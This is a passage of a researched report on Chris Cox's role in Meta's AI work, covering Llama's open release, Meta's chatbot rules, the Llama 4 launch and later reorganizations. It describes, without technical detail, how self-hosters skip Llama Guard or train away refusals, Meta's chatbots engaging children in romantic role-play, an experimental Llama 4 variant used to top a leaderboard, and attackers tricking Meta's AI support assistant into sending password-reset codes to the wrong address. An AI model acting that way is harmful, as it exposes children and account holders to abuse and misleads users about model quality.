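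At Bloomberg's technology summit in May 2024, Cox said that Meta's advantage in data was the public text and images on Facebook and Instagram. He said that Emu, Meta's image generator, made "really amazing quality images" because it had learned from Instagram. PetaPixel's *Meta is Using Your Instagram Photos to Train its 'Amazing' AI* (2024) reports that he said Meta did not train on "private stuff" or on posts that people shared only with friends.

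This did not reassure photographers. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers in Britain told PetaPixel that Meta was exploiting the work of people who had helped build Instagram, and that image generators now competed with them for jobs. Cox's distinction between public and private was little use to them, because a photographer who makes an account private to keep pictures out of the training data also hides them from potential clients.

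When asked about regulators in Bloomberg Live's *Meta's Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite* (2024), Cox said that transparency about the data and control over its use mattered most, and that the whole industry needed to improve on transparency. As an example of control, he said that Meta respected robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell automated programs what not to copy.

Ordinary users had less control than publishers did. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, denied to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had trained on Australians' posts going back to 2007, then admitted that it had. Fortune (2024) reported that adults there could not opt out unless they had kept their posts private. In April 2025 Meta said it would also start training on Europeans' public posts and comments, but not on private WhatsApp messages, according to Fortune's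 *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025).

Claybaugh's admission is consistent with what Cox said in May, when he was open about using public posts. But it also fits Cox's 2013 description of a privacy problem as a gap between what people expect and what happens. Someone who posted a public photo in 2007 expected other people to look at it, not Meta to train AI on it.

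### The case for open release

Cox's favorite argument for open release came from Facebook's history. He told the Bloomberg audience that the company he joined in 2005 ran on free software, such as the Linux operating system, because it could not afford commercial software. He said Llama could do the same for others, and mentioned a tool that helped doctors make decisions in local languages. At Morgan Stanley he added that openness attracted the researchers Meta wanted to hire, and that Meta got back the improvements outsiders made, such as making the model run better on particular chips. In CNBC's *Meta's Chief Product Officer Chris Cox talks new AR glasses* (2024), he had similarly said that openness made Meta's models improve faster.

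In 2024 Cox qualified his support for open source. He told Bloomberg's interviewers that he was "not a complete zealot about open source", that the race with China mattered a great deal, and that there were arguments for caution as models approached the frontier. He wanted a disciplined study of whom open source had helped in the past, in China and everywhere else.

Cox sounded more certain in April 2025 at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers. The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025) quotes his keynote. He recalled that two years earlier, during what he called "peak AI Doomer", colleagues had called the idea of open models "nuts" and asked why Meta should pay to train a model and then give it away. People outside the company had said that open models would fall into the hands of "bad guys". By 2025 he saw a general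 consensus that open source was "here to stay". He said it could be safer than closed software, "just like Linux", because people could inspect and improve it in the open.

The business case for releasing Llama openly is plausible, but the benefit to Meta is hard to measure. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that this benefit was "the big puzzle". Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called open release "a stroke of genius" and thought it had helped Meta catch up with its rivals. Developers wanted Llama, which had been downloaded 1.2 billion times by LlamaCon, but downloads don't measure how much their work improved it. Openness did not guarantee progress, since Llama 4 had been poorly received earlier that month.

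The comparison with Linux is weaker. A programmer can read Linux's source code, find a faulty line and fix it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Outsiders can test Llama's behavior and study its internal workings, which is valuable and much harder with a closed model, but Meta did not publish the training data. Updates also work differently, because most people who run Linux want the repaired version, while someone who wants a model to write malware has good reason to keep the old one.

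### Safeguards that users can leave out

When Bloomberg's interviewers asked about misuse in China, Cox pointed to Llama's license. Meta had consulted advisers on national security, cybersecurity and public health when writing the terms, which gave the company "some legal recourse". Six months later, Reuters reported that China's army had built AI applications for military use on an early version of Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no realistic way to enforce them against a foreign army.

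Meta also publishes technical safeguards for developers, including Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies text. Suppose a user asks an app built on Llama how to make a nerve agent. The app first sends Llama Guard the question and a list of forbidden categories, such as weapons and child exploitation. Llama Guard returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the category, and the app can refuse before the question reaches the main model. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer and the app has Llama Guard check that too, in case an innocent-looking question has produced a dangerous reply.

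All of this happens in the app, outside Llama's weights. People who run the weights on their own computers can send questions straight to the main model without installing the filter. Meta also trains its models to refuse some requests, and that training is in the weights, but further training can remove much of it. Clever prompts can also fool the filters of a company that keeps its weights private, but the company can then fix them for every user at once and close the abuser's account. Meta can do neither for a copy running on someone else's computer.

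At LlamaCon, Meta released a fourth version of Llama Guard and other security tools, listed in Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025). The tools are useful to a bank that wants to control what its chatbot says, but they do little to stop a fraudster.

Critics had warned of this kind of misuse since the first leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks", and in June 2023 two US senators warned Zuckerberg about fraud, malware and harassment. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who had helped persuade Cox to join, told Goldman that he did not oppose open models as such, but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

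Most of Meta's replies came from people other than Cox. Zuckerberg and his allies argued that closed models carried greater risks, and that regulating theoretical harms would stifle innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that Manohar Paluri, a vice president in generative AI, told a conference that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route". But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built many of the best models without taking that route.

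None of this answers Moskovitz's point. Meta could not withdraw a model after releasing it, so it had to be right about each new one beforehand, and a mistake would be more serious as the models improved. Cox partly conceded this in 2024, when he said the arguments for caution grew stronger near the frontier. In his LlamaCon speech, he treated the fear of misuse mainly as one people used to have.

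### The chatbot rules

The AI characters caused trouble unrelated to open weights, since Meta ran them itself. On the day they launched in September 2023, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, sent Zuckerberg a letter warning about the risks of chatbots for younger users. Markey (2023) wrote that companies including Meta risked repeating the mistakes of the past decade. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, including with children, and Meta changed their behavior, according to Nusca (2025).

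That August, Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. Global News carried the story under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's body, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed bots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make false statements about public figures if the bots added a disclaimer.

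Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Error is hard to accept as a full explanation because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

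The day after the Reuters report, Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded records from Meta and told the company to preserve its files for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Markey wrote again, complaining that Meta had revised the rules only because Reuters exposed them. Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them (The Decoder, 2025).

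Court filings in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general have since revealed some of the internal disagreement. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes messages from early 2024 in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that "GenAI leadership" had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Clegg asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". Stone said the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

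In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version. At the trial, the state presented internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 percent of the time, according to a reposted news report, *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*.

In March 2024, when employees were asking for parental controls, the GenAI group reported to Cox. He was therefore the senior executive over the group that turned the controls down, and he had publicly promoted chatbots with personalities. It is unclear from the published messages whether "GenAI leadership" meant Al-Dahle, people under him or Cox. By the time the rules became public, Meta had moved its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Fortune (2025) reported. Neither Reuters report names Cox or contains evidence that he wrote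 the rules, approved them or knew what they allowed.

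## Llama 4 and the loss of the generative AI unit

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, April 5, 2025, when the GenAI group still reported to Cox. Zuckerberg had predicted in 2024 that Llama would become the "most advanced in the industry", according to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). Cox had told investors at the Morgan Stanley conference in March that Llama 4 would handle speech natively, instead of converting a spoken question to text and the text answer back to speech.

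Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. All three use only part of their weights for each piece of text. Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses 17 billion at a time, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. Meta advertised that Scout could take in the equivalent of dozens of books at once. Both models could read text and images but wrote only text, so they lacked the native speech Cox had described. Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion weights, was still in training, but Meta said it already beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several mathematics and science tests.

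### The benchmark complaint and Behemoth

The trouble began when Meta announced that Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Visitors type a question and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns these votes into a score for each model. Meta had entered an "experimental" version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, that developers could not download. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

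Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it did not completely hide the difference. Still, the ranking was misleading, because the main point of an open model is that people can use the one they read about. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experimented with many custom variants.

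Some critics made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. Al-Dahle, who led the GenAI group, denied this outright. He said users were seeing uneven quality because the companies hosting the models needed time to get their software working properly. Nobody has publicly proved the accusation. But in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, after he had left Meta, LeCun said that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had quarrels with Meta by then, and he had not run the Llama 4 project, though he was the company's chief AI scientist at the time.

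Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had postponed the model's release from April to June and then to the fall or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4 and were considering changing its management. Keegan (2025), in *Falling behind its rivals and facing internal tension*, called Llama 4 a model that "never fully launched", which is accurate for Behemoth but not for Scout and Maverick.

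Bosworth later offered an explanation for Llama 4's problems in an interview with Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology. He said that an AI company needs some people improving its current model and others looking for new approaches. By his account, Meta had put everything into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", so it had too little new research to draw on for Llama 4. Bosworth said "we" and did not single out Cox or Al-Dahle. If he was right, the mistake dated from 2024 or earlier, and the people rushing to finish Llama 4 in early 2025 could have done little about it. Cox was in charge of the GenAI group throughout that period, and of FAIR from January 2024, so he shares responsibility for how Meta divided its researchers' time.

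### From Cox's memo to Wang's laboratory

Cox was still running Meta's generative AI work seven weeks after Llama 4's release. On May 27, he sent employees a memo that split the GenAI group in two. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, a unit responsible for the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR remained separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.

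Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organization "more ownership", reduce the dependencies between teams, and spell out those that remained. Meta hoped that smaller teams would ship products faster. It cut no jobs and no executives left, but Al-Dahle, who had run the whole group, now ran half of it with Frenkel.

The new structure lasted about five weeks. On June 10, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had chosen Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, to lead a new effort to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Scale prepared training data for AI companies, and Meta had already invested in it. Meta spent $14.3 billion to buy a large stake in Scale and hire Wang and a handful of his engineers and researchers.

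On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to employees. He named Wang chief AI officer and put the foundations, product and FAIR teams into the division, along with a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would lead products and applied research. In August, with the new laboratory now called TBD Lab, for "to be determined", Wang reorganized the division again. He dissolved AGI Foundations, whose two leaders began reporting to him.

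### When Cox lost the unit

CNBC reported in December 2025 that Cox no longer oversaw the former GenAI unit "after the botched release", citing people at or close to Meta who asked not to be named. However, Meta's official biography of Cox still listed "Generative AI" and "AI Research" among the organizations he led on December 1, 2026.

The biography is almost certainly out of date. Cox had broken up the generative AI group in May 2025, so the page describes him as leading a group that had not existed for a year and a half. It also conflicts with Meta's *Media gallery*, which lists Wang as chief AI officer and Cox as chief product officer.

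Documents for investors are usually written more carefully, but Meta's only partly settle the question. In July 2026, the executive biographies that Meta publishes for shareholders described Cox as leading "its apps and technologies", which is vague enough to fit either account. The same page omits Wang and credits Bosworth with leading Meta's efforts in AI, among other things. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, gives Cox's titles and dates but no duties. According to the statement, the company "rebuilt the foundations of our AI program" in 2025 by hiring new people and forming Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta would be unlikely to describe its AI program that way if the previous leadership were still running it.

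Cox lost the generative AI teams between May 27, when he was still directing them, and June 30, by which time they were all in Wang's division. Zuckerberg's June 30 memo is the best evidence for the timing. The August reorganization only removed what was left of the structure Cox had designed.

It is hard to say how far Cox's loss of the unit was a punishment. CNBC's sources called Llama 4 a significant catalyst for the shake-up, and LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. But Zuckerberg also moved FAIR, which had not been responsible for Llama 4. He probably had to offer control of all of Meta's AI research to recruit someone like Wang, in which case Cox would have lost the unit even if Zuckerberg had no complaint about him.

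Cox received a bonus of about $2.3 million for 2025, the same as Bosworth. The amount does not show how Meta judged his work, because the company bases executives' bonuses on its own performance and ignores their individual results.

### What the new model should be for

Cox remained in charge of the apps, which were among the main users of the work of a division he used to run. By the end of 2025, he and the division's new head disagreed about what it should build.

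The New York Times reported the dispute that December in Tan's *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*. TBD Lab's offices were next to Zuckerberg's, and he wanted to keep the team away from the company's bureaucracy. According to Tan's sources, whose account Sherwood News summarizes, Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train Meta's new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the social media feeds and the advertising business. Wang answered that Meta should catch up with the best models from OpenAI and Google before worrying about products.

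There was a good commercial case for Cox and Bosworth's position. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was $46.6 billion in one quarter of 2025, so a small improvement in what people see or which advertisements they click is worth a great deal. Meta also has data about what people post and respond to that OpenAI cannot buy. Suppose someone uploads an uncaptioned video of bread dough rising. A ranking system that relies on past clicks has no data on the video until people have watched it. A model trained on millions of similar posts could recognize what it shows and offer it at once to people who like baking.

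Fortune (2025) argued in August that the central mission of Meta's AI was still to improve products that keep people on its platforms, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had made artificial general intelligence their central mission.

Wang's case was that companies should build a strong general model first. Training a leading model takes months and an enormous number of chips, and making it good at ranking posts takes time away from reasoning and programming. A company can later train a strong general model further for feeds, advertising or anything else, but it cannot make a weak model strong by adding more Instagram captions. Wang also needed to keep his researchers. TBD Lab's staff saw many Meta executives as interested only in social media, while the staff wanted to build "godlike A.I. superintelligence", according to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the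 Company* (2025), another summary of Tan's article.

Wang seems to have been right about the order. Meta's advertising seems to have been improving already without his model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in November 2025 that Gem, a separate Meta system for recommending ads, had raised the rate at which ads led to sales or other results in the second quarter of that year, according to CNBC. Meta lacked a general model good enough to build new products on. When it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025, it had to rely on models from two outside companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Bosworth's explanation of Llama 4 also supports Wang, because he said the company had concentrated on its current model and neglected the next one.

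Tan's sources said that Bosworth had been asked to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, his division for glasses and virtual reality, to pay for Wang's team. In its reported reply to the Times, which was mostly about money, Meta disputed this and said that the following year's budget was not final.

The two camps also worked differently. Product teams at Meta traditionally consulted the design, feed, privacy and other groups before a launch, partly to keep the apps consistent. Cox had built the first of those product and design teams. CNBC's sources said that the new leaders, Friedman above all, saw the process as a bottleneck, and their motto was "Demo, don't memo". Wang's researchers did not use Workplace, the internal network where Meta's employees had long shared their work. The older process was slow, but it let people object before a product reached billions of users.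 Former employees told CNBC that Friedman's team had rushed Vibes to market.

### The Muse models

Many people at Meta expected TBD Lab's model, known internally as Avocado, by the end of 2025. By December the plan was for early 2026, although a spokesperson told CNBC that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". On April 8, 2026, Zuckerberg announced a new family of models, Muse, and its first member, Muse Spark. Peers reported in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* that Meta's stock rose 6.5 percent on a day when the whole market was up. Meta said its team had spent nine months rebuilding the way it made models, including how it designed them and selected training data.

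Muse Spark was a closed model, though Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly. By contrast, Cox had told developers in April 2025 that open source was "here to stay". Three months after that speech, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but a Meta spokesperson said the same month that the company's position had not changed.

Two things besides safety pushed Meta toward closed models. Some employees were upset that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used parts of Llama's design in its R1 model, which competed with Meta's own. Meta also wanted revenue, and it is difficult to sell access to a model that anyone can download for free. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) had reported in December that Zuckerberg was personally involved in the shift to a model customers would pay for.

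Meta built the general model first, as Wang wanted, but Cox and Bosworth's view of the model's purpose has since gained ground. In March 2026, before Muse Spark was out, Meta set up an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth. According to Fortune (2026), many people saw this as a hedge in case Wang's longer-term research was slow to produce anything useful. The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* reports that Muse Spark and its successors should improve the targeting of content and advertising, as well as run assistants, business agents and glasses.

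On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) told investors that AI was "accelerating every major part of our core business" and put better apps and advertising ahead of new agents and sales to companies. Meta did not say how much of the improvement came from Muse and how much from older systems such as Gem, so the call does not show that the new model has paid for itself.

### Cox in 2026

In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. It moved another 7,000 to different jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Meta had also begun recording the clicks and keystrokes of its American employees as training data for AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition to stop it, and the company responded by letting people pause the recording for up to half an hour and ask for exemptions.

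Instagram, part of Cox's organization, was among the teams with extra work because of the cuts. At a meeting open to all Instagram staff in June, he called the environment "difficult" and "brutal", according to WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026). He also referred to "the insanity of this company" and compared the period to running a marathon, The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reports. Bosworth was blunter about the cause, telling employees that the AI reorganization had been "atrocious" and that morale was close to the worst he had seen in 20 years.

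On May 30, attackers took over a number of Instagram accounts, some belonging to well-known people, reportedly by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into sending a password-reset code to the wrong email address. The Next Web reports that reassignments had left Meta's security teams badly understaffed at the time. Instagram was one of Cox's apps, but the reports do not establish whether he had any say in the reassignments or in letting the assistant send reset codes.

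Meta has since handed another part of its AI business to a newcomer. On September 28 Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, to be run by CJ Desai, then chief executive of the database company MongoDB. The platform will sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools to businesses, according to *Next major pillar* (Dina, 2026), and MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27 percent on the news. In March 2025 Cox had named businesses as the most likely early source of revenue from Meta's AI. At the beginning of December 2026 he was still chief product officer, and Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, Meta's text-based social network, were listed under him.
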